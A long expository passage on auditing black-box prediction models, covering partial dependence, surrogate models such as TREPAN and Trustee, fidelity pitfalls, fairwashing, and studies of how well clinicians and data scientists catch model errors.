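Here F is the network's prediction function, xᵢ is the data for patient i, and n is the number of patients. To test for the asthma association, an auditor sets asthma to "yes" for every patient and averages the predictions, then does the same with "no" and compares the two averages. For age, the auditor repeats the calculation at many values to get a curve. The procedure doesn't require access to the weights, so the pneumonia team's trained network and 4,352 test patients would be enough to run it.

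Partial dependence can tell apart the three models with identical scores. If 10% of patients have both asthma and an inhaler, changing asthma from "no" to "yes" lowers the average risk from 10.0% to 5.7% in model A, leaves it unchanged in model B, and raises it from 9.4% to 13.4% in model C. But partial dependence tells the models apart using predictions for patients with asthma and no inhaler, and the records contain no such patients. The network had no examples to learn their risk from, so its predictions for them are weak evidence of how well it would do if such patients arrived.

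The average can also hide effects that cancel out. In the emergency department example, if half of all patients come through that department, setting asthma to "yes" raises the average prediction from 10% to 11.3%. This looks reassuring, but the prediction falls for half of the patients. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) shows more generally that no single set of curves can perfectly describe a model that contains interactions, and that different methods distribute the interactions among the curves differently.

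The direction test from the bladder cancer study avoids this problem because it checks patients one at a time. In the emergency department example, it would show a fall in predicted risk for every patient who came through that department. But it still changes one input and holds the rest fixed, so it can create unrealistic patients, as partial dependence does.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues similarly checked a neural network trained on 9,861 credit records. For 16 of the inputs, lenders expect risk to move in a particular direction. Curves fitted to the network's predictions moved in the expected direction for 15 of them. The exception was the number of months since a person last opened a credit account. Predicted risk should fall as this number rises, but the curve went up, and partial dependence showed the same rise. The researchers then set the input to values across its range for every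 record and ran the network again. The prediction rose for 70% of the records, which confirmed that the network itself had the reversed association, but also showed that it did not hold for everyone, which the average curve could not show.

A subgroup comparison uses only real patients. The auditor averages the network's predictions for patients with asthma and for those without it. Models A, B and C all give the same averages, 5.7% with asthma and 10.0% without, because the comparison measures how predictions differ between the groups, not which input is responsible.

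Comparing average predictions for patients with and without asthma can mislead, because the groups may differ in other ways. In the made-up data with two age groups, 37.5% of the asthmatic patients are under 50, compared with 19% of the others. A model that ignores asthma would still predict an average risk of 9.0% for asthmatic patients and 11.1% for the rest. The auditor should therefore compare patients of similar age, and also check the predictions against the recorded death rates, which in these data is 6.0% for asthmatic patients. An average prediction near 9% for them would suggest that the network has not learned the association, while one near 6% would suggest that it has, either through the asthma entry or through something related to it.

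These tests describe one trained network, so a hospital that retrains its model every year has to repeat them. Running them on many near-best models shows how much the answer is likely to change. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) compares the best model's partial dependence curve with an interval calculated from all the near-best models. In an energy-efficiency example, 90% of the best model's curve for surface area lay inside the interval.

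*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) treats agreement between models as strong evidence that an effect is a stable feature of the underlying phenomenon. Agreement is weaker evidence for an association like the one with asthma, because confounding by treatment could produce it in every accurate model. Agreement does make it more likely that the next network trained on the same records will also learn the association.

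A computer can quickly run these tests on all 46 inputs in the pneumonia data. But there are also 1,035 pairs of inputs and 15,180 groups of three, and people have to judge whether each odd result makes sense. An outcome model helps narrow the search, since an implausible term in it gives the auditor a specific input to test on the network first.

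## What does an interpretable model fitted to the network's own outputs show?

A surrogate, which is an interpretable model fitted to the network's predictions, approximately describes how the network turns inputs into predictions. It can reveal that the network depends on something irrelevant, such as the file format of its training data. But a surrogate can match nearly all of the network's predictions and still be wrong about a small group of patients or about which input the network uses, so an auditor should confirm any surprising finding by testing the network itself.

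### Turning a network into rules

Researchers have extracted rules from trained networks since the 1990s. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes TREPAN, a method that uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It grows a decision tree that predicts the network's answers instead of the recorded outcomes.

An ordinary tree-building program runs short of data because every split leaves fewer patients for the next one. TREPAN can generate as many patients as it needs and have the network classify them. In the published experiments, it used at least 1,000 patients, real and generated, to choose each split. A split can test a single condition or require a minimum number of conditions, such as "at least two of these three: low blood pressure, fast breathing, confusion". TREPAN stops dividing a group once the network almost certainly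 gives everyone in it the same answer. It also stops growing the tree at a size limit, which was 15 splits in the experiments.

On four datasets, TREPAN's trees gave the same answer as the network for 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. For heart disease, the network was right for 84.5% of patients, TREPAN's tree for 81.8%, and a tree learned directly from the patient records for 71.0%. The heart disease dataset had only 303 patients, so the extra cases labelled by the network probably helped TREPAN's tree.

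The invented patients are also a weakness, because TREPAN draws each input separately and so ignores links between inputs. In the earlier example, 10% of patients have both asthma and an inhaler, and nobody has only one of them. If TREPAN draws the two entries separately, 18% of the invented patients have one without the other and only 1% have both. The tree then partly describes how the network treats patients who never occur.

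In *REM*, Shams, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) go through the network layer by layer instead. Their method, REM-D, starts with a rule about the output, such as "if output unit 1 is above 0.5, predict class 1". It then learns rules that predict this condition from the units in the last hidden layer. Those rules contain conditions on hidden units, so REM-D learns rules that predict each of these conditions from the previous layer, and repeats this until every condition is about an input. Along the way it deletes rules that contradict themselves, such as "over 65 and under 46".

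The number of rules can grow very quickly. If a rule has two conditions, and the layer below gives two ways to meet the first and three to meet the second, substitution produces six rules. With five conditions and three ways to meet each, it produces 243. In the worst case, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of layers, although pruning usually keeps it far below that.

The researchers tried REM-D on networks with two hidden layers, using the activity of about 1,000 genes in breast tumours. For a network that distinguished ductal from lobular tumours, REM-D extracted a median of 137 rules, with about four conditions each, in less than three minutes. Many of the rules used a gene called CDH1. Of the rules for lobular tumours that used this gene, nearly 80% required its activity to be low, which matches what biologists already knew about these tumours. This is a useful check,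 but an auditor would still have to read well over a hundred rules.

Examining a network layer by layer requires access to its internal values. Lenders and makers of court software rarely provide that access, so most outside audits must rely on inputs and outputs.

### What fidelity measures

For a model that assigns classes, fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate g gives the same answer as the network F:

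fidelity = (number of cases with g(x) = F(x)) / (number of cases)

High overall fidelity can hide a surrogate's complete failure on a small group. Suppose a network sorts 10,000 patients into low and high risk, and it labels as low-risk all 300 patients who are over 65 and have asthma. The surrogate contains the rule "if the patient is over 65, predict high risk" and does not mention asthma.

| Patients | Number | Same answer from both models | Fidelity |
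|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 with asthma | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone else | 9,700 | 9,500 | 97.9% |
| All patients | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95.0% |

An auditor who trusted the surrogate because of its 95% fidelity would conclude that the network treats older asthmatic patients as high-risk, when it actually treats them as low-risk. Demanding higher fidelity doesn't help much, because a surrogate could reach 97% and still be wrong about all 300 of these patients.

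TREPAN's way of choosing where to split makes this kind of failure more likely. At each step, it divides the group with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that fall into the group. A group with 3% of patients and zero fidelity scores 0.03. A group with half the patients and 90% fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN divides it first and may hit the size limit before dividing the smaller one. This order is right for raising overall fidelity, but an auditor looking for a dangerous rule about a few patients needs a different one.

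For models that predict a number, researchers often measure fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ(F(x) − g(x))² / Σ(F(x) − F̄)²

F̄ is the network's average output. Suppose the network's log-odds have a variance of 1, and the network subtracts 0.6 from the log-odds of the 3% of patients who have asthma. If asthma is unrelated to the other inputs, a surrogate that reproduces everything except this effect misses 0.03 × 0.97 × 0.6², or about 0.01, of the variance, so its R² is about 0.99.

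Fidelity measured on predicted classes is also misleading when one class is rare. If a network gives only 2% of pneumonia patients a risk of death above 50%, a surrogate that predicts survival for everyone has 98% fidelity but doesn't identify who is at risk. Auditors of risk models should therefore fit the surrogate to the network's probabilities or log-odds.

The same problem affects the 88.4% fidelity that Shams and colleagues report for tumour type. Because 91.3% of the patients had ductal tumours and the network classified 88.2% of all patients correctly, it must have predicted "ductal" for at least 79.5%. A single rule that called every tumour ductal would have matched the network at least that often. Their result for oestrogen-receptor status is more informative because the classes were less unequal. For that task, 103 rules matched the network for 92.6% of patients.

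An auditor should calculate fidelity separately for every group that matters to the decision, including rare ones. If a group has too few real patients for this, the auditor can have the network classify additional cases from that group, as long as the cases are realistic.

### Comparing the surrogate with an outcome model

Tan and colleagues designed Distill-and-Compare for auditors who cannot query the model. They need only a table that lists people's inputs, their scores and what later happened to them. The method has five steps:

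1. Put the scores on the same scale as the outcomes.
2. Fit a surrogate to the scores and an outcome model to the outcomes, using the same type of additive model and the same people.
3. For each input, subtract the outcome model's curve from the surrogate's.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
5. Test whether the table lacks inputs that the score depends on.

The first step matters because a police score from 0 to 500 and a log-odds of re-offending are not comparable. In the Chicago police data, the observed risk hardly changed for scores below 350 and then rose steeply. The researchers fitted a rising curve that converts such scores to log-odds. This assumes that the developers meant higher scores to correspond consistently to higher observed risk. If they got the scale wrong, the conversion removes their mistake along with the distortion.

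Both models have to belong to the same class so that their curves can be subtracted. There is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another. A positive difference at an input value means the score assigns more risk to that value than the outcomes support.

To get confidence intervals for the difference between the two models' curves, the researchers refit both models on many splits of the data and record how much the curves vary. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. For example, suppose the surrogate's curve is −0.30 at age 18 and the outcome model's is +0.20, with variances of 0.02 and 0.03 and a covariance of 0.01. The difference is −0.50 with a variance of 0.03, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.84 to −0.16. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But each interval covers only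 one point on a curve, and an auditor who checks hundreds of points can expect some intervals to exclude zero by chance.

The last step tests for missing inputs by checking whether the surrogate's errors are correlated with the outcome model's. Suppose a score depends on employment history, which also predicts re-offending but is missing from the auditor's table. Both models will then tend to make errors on the same people. The test cannot detect a missing input that is unrelated to the outcome, because its absence would affect only the surrogate.

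### What the comparison found in four risk scores

Tan and colleagues applied the method to four scores. The table compares the typical error of their additive surrogate with pair terms to that of a random forest fitted to the same scores. The random forest is harder to read but can capture more complicated patterns.

| Score | Scale | Error of additive surrogate | Error of random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
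| Stop-and-frisk | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The first score served as a check because its formula was public. Other researchers had proposed it to predict whether a person stopped by New York police would have a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 inputs, the surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other input a weight of 0. This shows that the method works when the score is additive, though a plain linear model did equally well.

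The Chicago score was a harder test because only the list of inputs was known. The additive surrogate gave weight to the eight inputs the police said they used and none to the other eight. The random forest imitated the score more closely, so the surrogate probably missed some combinations of inputs.

Lending Club, an online lender, rated loans taken out between 2007 and 2011. The loans' actual outcomes showed that having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than it did later. The surrogate, fitted to the lender's ratings, showed a much smaller effect. The researchers suggest that the lender may have updated its model cautiously, with some delay, as the economy changed.

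For COMPAS, the two models agreed on how the number of prior offences relates to risk, which is some evidence that the surrogate is a reasonably accurate copy. They differed on race and gender. Judged against the outcomes, COMPAS overestimated risk for African American defendants and for women, and underestimated it for white defendants and for men. The outcomes are an imperfect standard, however, because past discrimination may have affected them too.

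The COMPAS surrogate was also the least accurate, typically off by 2 points on a 10-point scale. No other kind of model did better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only to 1.98, so a lack of data was probably not the main cause. The test for missing inputs gave a correlation between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores.

Missing inputs make the finding about race difficult to interpret. If COMPAS used a questionnaire answer that was related to race but missing from the data, the surrogate could attribute that answer's effect to race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue, as described earlier, that COMPAS need not depend on race once the analysis allows for a nonlinear effect of age. Neither analysis can settle whether COMPAS depends on race without the inputs it used.

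### A flat curve for race

Tan and colleagues include race in the surrogate even when the original model did not use it. They suggest that a flat race curve indicates both that the model did not use race and that it is not racially biased. The first conclusion is reasonable if the surrogate is accurate, but the second does not follow. If a lender's model uses postcodes that correlate closely with race, a surrogate given both inputs may correctly give all the weight to postcode. The race curve would then be flat even though the model systematically rejects people from one group.

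Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, measure this kind of influence without a surrogate. They change the other inputs as little as possible while making race impossible to predict from them, then run the original model on the altered data and see how much accuracy it loses. For example, if the median income is $30,000 in one group and $50,000 in the other, both become $40,000, and incomes at every other rank are adjusted the same way.

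A large loss of accuracy means the model relied on information about race, directly or through proxies. But the method alters one input at a time, so combinations of inputs may still reveal race. Adler and colleagues do not guarantee that it removes all of race's influence. The method also requires the auditor to query the model, which Distill-and-Compare does not.

### What carries over to neural networks

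Only one of the four scores, stop-and-frisk, had a known formula, which was a simple sum. None was known to be a neural network. The procedure can still be applied to one because it uses only inputs, scores and outcomes, but an additive surrogate may not describe a network accurately enough.

In the separate neural network study described earlier, Tan and colleagues tested this on simulated data from an additive formula with known curves. They trained a large network that learned the formula well and a small one with more than three times the error. The large network's surrogate followed the true curves closely, while the small network's captured only their general shape, so the surrogates reflected more than patterns in the data. The surrogates also helped predict where the networks would go wrong. The large network's error was 0.14 overall but 0.17 on cases chosen because its surrogate's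 curves departed from the true ones there.

A similar test used the pneumonia records. One network learned from exact values of blood oxygen and breathing rate, and another from values that medical experts had grouped into ranges. Each network's surrogate received the exact values. Only the second network's surrogate showed steps at the edges of the ranges, so it had picked up something specific to that network.

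The additive surrogate fitted the pneumonia network better than partial dependence curves did, with a typical error of 0.35 on the log-odds scale compared with 0.47. If the network gives a patient a 10% risk, an error of 0.35 means the surrogate predicts about 7% or 14%. This error is nearly as large as the illustrative asthma effect of −0.4 used earlier. The surrogate could still estimate the average effect of asthma well, because errors for individual patients can cancel out, but the study does not report the surrogate's asthma term.

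Surrogates have more trouble with combinations of inputs. When the researchers added terms to the simulated formula that depended on several inputs together, the surrogates' error for the large network rose from 0.07–0.08 to 0.35. One of these terms multiplied two inputs, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Its average effect was zero, so it did not appear in the curve for the second input. A surrogate without pair terms would likewise miss a network's opposite effects for emergency and other asthmatic patients.

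### Decision trees for network security

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, used surrogates to audit published models that classify internet traffic. Their program, Trustee, fits a decision tree to a sample of the audited model's predictions, adds the cases the tree gets wrong to the data again so that they count for more, and repeats. In the recommended settings, it does this 50 times, keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, and prunes it to the ten branches that cover the most cases. It runs the whole procedure ten times and returns the tree whose predictions agree best with those of the others.

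One of the audited models was a neural network that distinguished traffic sent through a VPN, an encrypted connection, from ordinary traffic. Its developers had reported almost perfect accuracy. The network received the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, and Trustee reproduced all of its decisions on the test data with a decision tree of only three questions. Each question was about a single byte near the start of the recording, in a part unrelated to whether the traffic used a VPN.

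This was because the two classes had mostly been recorded in different formats, which the network had learned to recognise. Ordinary sessions always included an extra header, while about 90% of the VPN sessions did not, so the same position held different information in the two classes. In most VPN sessions, byte 49 was a code for the type of connection, with a value of 6 or 17. In ordinary sessions, it was part of a computer's hardware address and usually had a higher value.

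Jacobs and colleagues then checked the tree against the network by changing the three bytes in the VPN sessions to look like those in ordinary traffic. This change would have made the tree misclassify every VPN session. The table shows the network's average F1 score, an accuracy measure for which 1 is perfect.

| Bytes changed | Network's F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
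| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes made no difference to the network, so removing them would not have repaired it. The network relied on the recording format, as the tree suggested, but it could also recognise the format from many other bytes. The tree needed only three because they were enough to reproduce the network's answers on unaltered data with perfect fidelity.

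In another case, testing better supported the tree's explanation. Kitsune, a group of small neural networks, learns what normal traffic looks like and gives unusual traffic a high score. On recordings of Mirai, an attack that takes over household devices, a small tree reproduced 94% of the variation in Kitsune's scores using little more than the number of packets sent per unit of time. When Jacobs and colleagues spread the attack's packets over a longer period, the scores fell into the range for normal traffic, so an attacker could escape detection by sending packets more slowly.

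*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026), a later study, supports the finding about the VPN data. It examined the same dataset directly and found that identifiers attached to each connection reveal much about the class on their own. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) presents a tool that searches traffic data for such shortcuts without examining a trained model. Searching the data lets developers find shortcuts before they train a model, but it cannot show which ones a particular network has learned.

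The Trustee team has since reported on nine models from eight papers, including two recent ones based on the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) judges none of the nine credible and traces every failure to the training data. This does not mean that all such models are flawed, because the team chose the papers informally from those whose results it could reproduce, and all nine models had suspiciously high scores.

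### Objections to surrogates

One objection is that surrogates are least accurate for the rare cases that an audit most needs to cover. Trustee's developers deliberately made this worse by pruning the smallest branches, which they regard as mostly overfitting. Pruning is sensible for finding a flaw that affects most of the traffic, but it could remove a rule about asthma. Jacobs and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say that a suspicious tree, if further checks confirm the problem, can show that a model is untrustworthy, but that no tree can show that a model is safe just by looking sensible.

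A more flexible surrogate can reduce the problem. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms that divide the cases with a small tree and fit a separate additive model in each part. For example, a tree that first split patients by how they arrived at the hospital would show the opposite effects of asthma in emergency patients and others. The algorithm still has to find that split, and each additional part adds another set of curves for the auditor to read.

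Small changes in the data can also change a tree a great deal. If two questions are almost equally good at the top of a tree, a few different cases can determine which is chosen, and every later split then changes. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that many published trees may reflect the particular sample more than the model they describe. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) raises the same concern and criticises earlier work for ignoring it.

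An auditor who can query the network can generate more cases until the choice of split stops changing, which is not possible with ordinary trees. This can take many cases, because the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two competing splits. A gap one tenth as large requires about 100 times as many cases.

Trustee deals with instability by choosing the most typical of several trees. When Jacobs and colleagues ran it 50 times on one problem without this step, most trees agreed closely with the others, but a few agreed on only about 80% of cases. Choosing a typical tree avoids those few, but it does not ensure that the tree's splits are the right ones, because trees with different splits can give the same answers.

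A company could also use a surrogate to make a harmful network look harmless, a practice known as fairwashing. In the example of asthma and inhalers, models A, B and C make identical predictions for every recorded patient, so each is a perfect surrogate for the others. A company whose network works like model A, in which asthma lowers the predicted risk, could publish model C, in which asthma raises it, and truthfully report a fidelity of 100%.

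A dishonest developer could also exploit the invented patients that some methods use, by training the network to recognise impossible combinations of inputs and give sensible-looking predictions for them. A tree grown mainly from invented patients would then describe this harmless behaviour, even though the network behaved differently on real patients.

Auditors can protect themselves by fitting their own surrogates to predictions for real people whom the company did not choose. They should fit several, because if asthma looks harmful in one and protective in another, they will know that they cannot separate asthma from the inhaler using that data. The subgroup comparison described earlier would expose the danger whichever surrogate the company had published.

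Some critics argue for using an interpretable model from the start instead of explaining a network afterwards. Willinger and colleagues agree with much of this, but reply that experts in their field often cannot agree on which inputs a readable model should have. A surrogate can be a better readable model than one fitted directly to the outcomes, as TREPAN's tree for heart disease was. But replacing the network can reduce accuracy. In the breast cancer study, the network identified oestrogen-receptor status correctly for 95.7% of patients and the extracted rules for 92.1%.

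## Who decides that an association is implausible, and how reliable is that judgement?

People who know the subject decide, and in medicine that usually means doctors. They are good at spotting associations that deserve investigation, but less good at telling whether the data or their own expectations are wrong. In a study of intensive care records, researchers examined the 12 rules on which clinicians' judgements differed most from the data. They attributed three of the differences to the data and six to the clinicians. Experiments also show that people often overlook errors in models they can read.

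Some researchers check only whether a rule's inputs are relevant. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) sorts the inputs of each learned rule into families of clinical concepts, so a heart disease rule that uses the type of chest pain counts as evidence about blood supply to the heart. This does not show whether the rule moves the prediction in the right direction. The asthma rule would pass, since asthma is relevant to pneumonia. *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) has judges, including language models, rate whether learned formulas fit textbook knowledge, but warns that these judges do not replace experts in the field.

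### Ranking risk without seeing the outcomes

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, found a way to measure how far doctors disagree with a model. They applied RuleFit, the weighted-rule method described earlier, to 24,508 intensive care cases in Boston between 2001 and 2008 to predict deaths in hospital. RuleFit produced 126 rules from 17 inputs. Each rule picks out a subgroup, such as patients over 75 with low blood pressure and reduced consciousness.

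Fifteen clinicians then rated each subgroup's risk on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". They saw the subgroup's typical values and ranges next to those of all patients, but not its death rate. Each clinician took an average of 41 minutes to rate all 126 subgroups, or about 20 seconds per subgroup.

Hiding the death rates until the doctors had estimated the risk was a sensible precaution, because it kept them from adjusting their estimates to fit the data. A doctor who already knows that asthmatic patients died less often can usually think of a reason for it, and may then stop finding it odd.

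The researchers ranked the rules twice, from lowest to highest risk, and subtracted one rank from the other:

ΔRank = empirical rank − clinician rank

The empirical rank comes from recorded death rates and the clinician rank from average ratings. If asthmatic patients ranked 20th out of 126 by death rate but 90th by the clinicians' ratings, their ΔRank would be −70. A large negative value means that clinicians expect much more danger than the recorded death rates indicate, which is the pattern to look for in a model that decides who can go without care.

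ΔRank compares positions in a ranking rather than risks, so when many subgroups have almost the same death rate, a small difference in risk can move a rule many places. A large value is therefore a reason to investigate the rule, not proof of an error. Overall, the clinicians' ratings matched the data well. When Gennatas and colleagues sorted the rules into five groups by rating, the average death rate rose from each group to the next.

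### Who was right when clinicians and data disagreed?

The researchers investigated the six rules with the most negative ΔRank and the six with the most positive. The table gives examples.

| Subgroup | ΔRank | The researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very low coma scores, but good oxygen and kidney values | −43 | The database gave patients with breathing tubes the lowest coma score |
| Median age about 81, but mostly alert and with normal kidney function | −48 and −44 | Clinicians overestimated the risk of old age |
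| Mostly alert, but with high bilirubin and blood urea nitrogen | +37 | Clinicians underestimated the risk |
| High oxygen ratio and a fast heart rate | +37 or more | The oxygen ratio carried information about who had a breathing tube |

The coma score measures how well a patient responds to speech and touch. Staff cannot assess this in intubated patients, who have a tube in the windpipe, and the database recorded the lowest possible score for them. The clinicians took that score to mean that the patient was gravely ill. In a later version of the database, Gennatas and colleagues found that 19% of intubated patients died, compared with 28% of patients who had very low scores and no tube. A rule that pools the two groups gives a risk of about 20%, which is much too low for an unresponsive patient without a tube.

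Intubation was also a hidden confounder, because it affected the risk of death and was not among the 17 inputs. It distorted the oxygen (P/F) ratio. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, few of whom were intubated, and the developers had filled the gaps with the average. Most patients with a real measurement were intubated. Among patients with a ratio above about 337, 13% of those who were intubated died, compared with 4.6% of those who were not. The clinicians had rated these patients as having healthy lungs, but the death rate in the data came mostly from people on ventilators.

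The ratings showed where to look, but much of the explanation came from people other than the raters. The team that runs the database confirmed how it had coded the coma scores, and Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan had pointed out the problem with the missing oxygen ratios. So an audit also needs someone who knows how the records were made.

Gennatas and colleagues attribute six of the 12 disagreements to the clinicians, two about old age and four about blood urea nitrogen or bilirubin. Their explanation for the old-age disagreements is reasonable but unproven. If doctors admit only the fitter 80-year-olds to intensive care, the clinicians may still be right about 80-year-olds in general, even though the data are accurate for those admitted.

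The other three rules combined low coma scores with slower heart rates. The researchers do not determine who was wrong about these, but the miscoded coma scores could be responsible. By their account, an auditor who deleted all 12 rules would have removed at least as many sound rules as faulty ones.

### Does removing the disputed rules improve the model?

Removing disputed rules made the intensive care model less accurate on patients from the original data but more accurate when the data changed. Gennatas and colleagues tested the model on the same patients after the database team had recoded many of the inputs, and on new patients from 2008 to 2012. On both sets, the AUC rose when the researchers removed the rules on which clinicians and data disagreed most. It fell again when they kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, probably because the model had become too simple.

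The clinicians' knowledge also reduced the amount of data needed. When the researchers trained on the original records and tested on the recoded ones, models without the more disputed rules stopped improving after about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for models with all the rules.

The benefit disappeared when the training and test data both came from the recoded version, so a developer who used only a random test set from the same records would conclude that the clinicians' input did not help. Gennatas and colleagues recommend using separate data, ideally from another hospital, to choose how far to trust the clinicians, though all their own data came from one hospital. They removed rules according to how strongly the clinicians disagreed with them, whether or not the clinicians were right, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing the real faults.

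### What is a clean review worth?

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, applied the same method to children on ventilators and reported no major problem in the data. Their model predicts whether a child will be successfully off the ventilator 12 hours later. They trained it at one children's hospital and tested it there and at a second hospital in the same health system. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists each spent about 20 minutes reviewing its 46 rules.

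The clinicians' average ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the subgroups' success rates. Removing the three most disputed rules raised the AUC at the second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799, an increase the researchers call unlikely to matter clinically.

The largest disagreement was about children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours and were less sedated than average. None of them came off it successfully within the next 12 hours in the training data, so their rule ranked first out of 46, ordered from least to most likely to succeed. The clinicians ranked it 43rd. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the short time on the ventilator misled them. However, the clinicians were right to doubt a rate of zero, since the success rate for the same subgroup was about 20% in the first hospital's test data and 40% at the second hospital.

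More generally, the clean result warrants caution because the reviewers may share biases that the model has learned. The study recorded the same outcome whether an attempt to remove the tube failed or nobody tried, so the model mostly predicts when clinicians choose to try. The reviewers worked in the same units and made or influenced those choices. If they habitually wait too long with some children, the model will learn that habit and the reviewers will find it reasonable. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that experts who share a bias add nothing useful.

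A review that finds no serious flaw is stronger evidence that a model is sound when reviewers catch a larger share of flawed models. Suppose that 30% of models like this one have a serious flaw and that reviewers never object to a sound model. If reviewers catch 90% of the flawed models, a clean review lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to about 4%, but only to about 22% if they catch a third.

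### How often do people notice an error?

In one test, only about a third of data scientists noticed an obvious artefact in a curve. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, so predicted income jumped at exactly 38. Six participants saw the curves of an additive model and five saw SHAP plots.

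The researchers asked each participant directly about the link between age and income. Only four of the 11 expressed doubt. One of the others noted that age 38 had the largest effect, was not sure why, and concluded that it "makes sense". The test covered six common problems, including duplicate categories and redundant inputs, and participants identified an average of 2.5. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

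Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw plots with scrambled labels, which presented the least important inputs as the most important. They had less confidence in the model, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicion or to oppose using it. Across the survey, about two thirds rated the model as ready to use. People with more experience were more sceptical. One participant explained that widowed people probably earned more because they inherited assets, and this kind of story can make any association look reasonable.

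A labour economist might have done better than these participants, who knew about data but not about the economics of income. However, recognising the jump at age 38 as implausible required no special knowledge, since nobody's income depends on being exactly 38.

A readable model can make people worse at correcting its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a small one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who did not.

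The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a message that the apartment was unusual. The researchers think the weights overloaded people with numbers and distracted them from the apartment.

Reading a model may still be useful for an audit, because an auditor examines the weights, while the participants in these experiments judged one apartment at a time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues examined the weights, saw that the model valued bathrooms too highly, and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit that weakness. They say that this would have been harder with a model they could not read. The experiments are better evidence against relying on doctors to catch a model's errors during routine use, when they are thinking about a patient.

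Expertise may not solve the problem either. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts rated a model's advice as worse than non-experts did, but made about as many errors as non-experts when the advice was wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding a map of the image regions behind each prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The study measured overall accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence of whether the maps helped surgeons catch the model's mistakes.

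### Why some doctors do not want to see the rules

All four doctors in a German study said that rule-based explanations for a system that recommends ventilator settings were unsuitable for clinical work. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, showed them mock-ups of an if-then rule and a decision tree. Like a surrogate, each was meant to approximate how the system had reached a recommendation. Three of the doctors found them easy to understand, and the fourth did not answer that question.

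The doctors worried that the rules would make the system look simpler than it was and that inexperienced staff would learn unvalidated medical rules. Two of them wrote that the rules gave "false security", and a third made the same objection. A warning that the rules were only approximations would take more of users' attention.

This was a very small group who had all already worked on the project, and they were judging sketches without real patient data. The doctors objected so strongly that the researchers did not show the rules to the nurses in the study. Their objection is still a good one, because a surrogate can fail badly on a small subgroup. Rules that are useful in an audit may be harmful on a bedside screen, since a doctor adjusting a ventilator at night cannot measure fidelity or rerun the network to check a suspicious rule, as an auditor can.

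### When plausibility misleads

A plausible association can be as dangerous as an odd one, and it is harder to catch. In the intensive care study, a random forest trained on the data used the oxygen ratio as a proxy for having a breathing tube, while the clinicians were thinking about lung function. The ratio was both the model's most important input and the one that best explained the clinicians' ratings, so an auditor who compared the two would have been reassured. The angina diagnosis in the heart attack models described earlier would have passed an audit in the same way.

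*A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) notes that data scientists accept an explanation more readily if it fits what they already believed about the model. An audit that investigates only surprising associations has the same bias.

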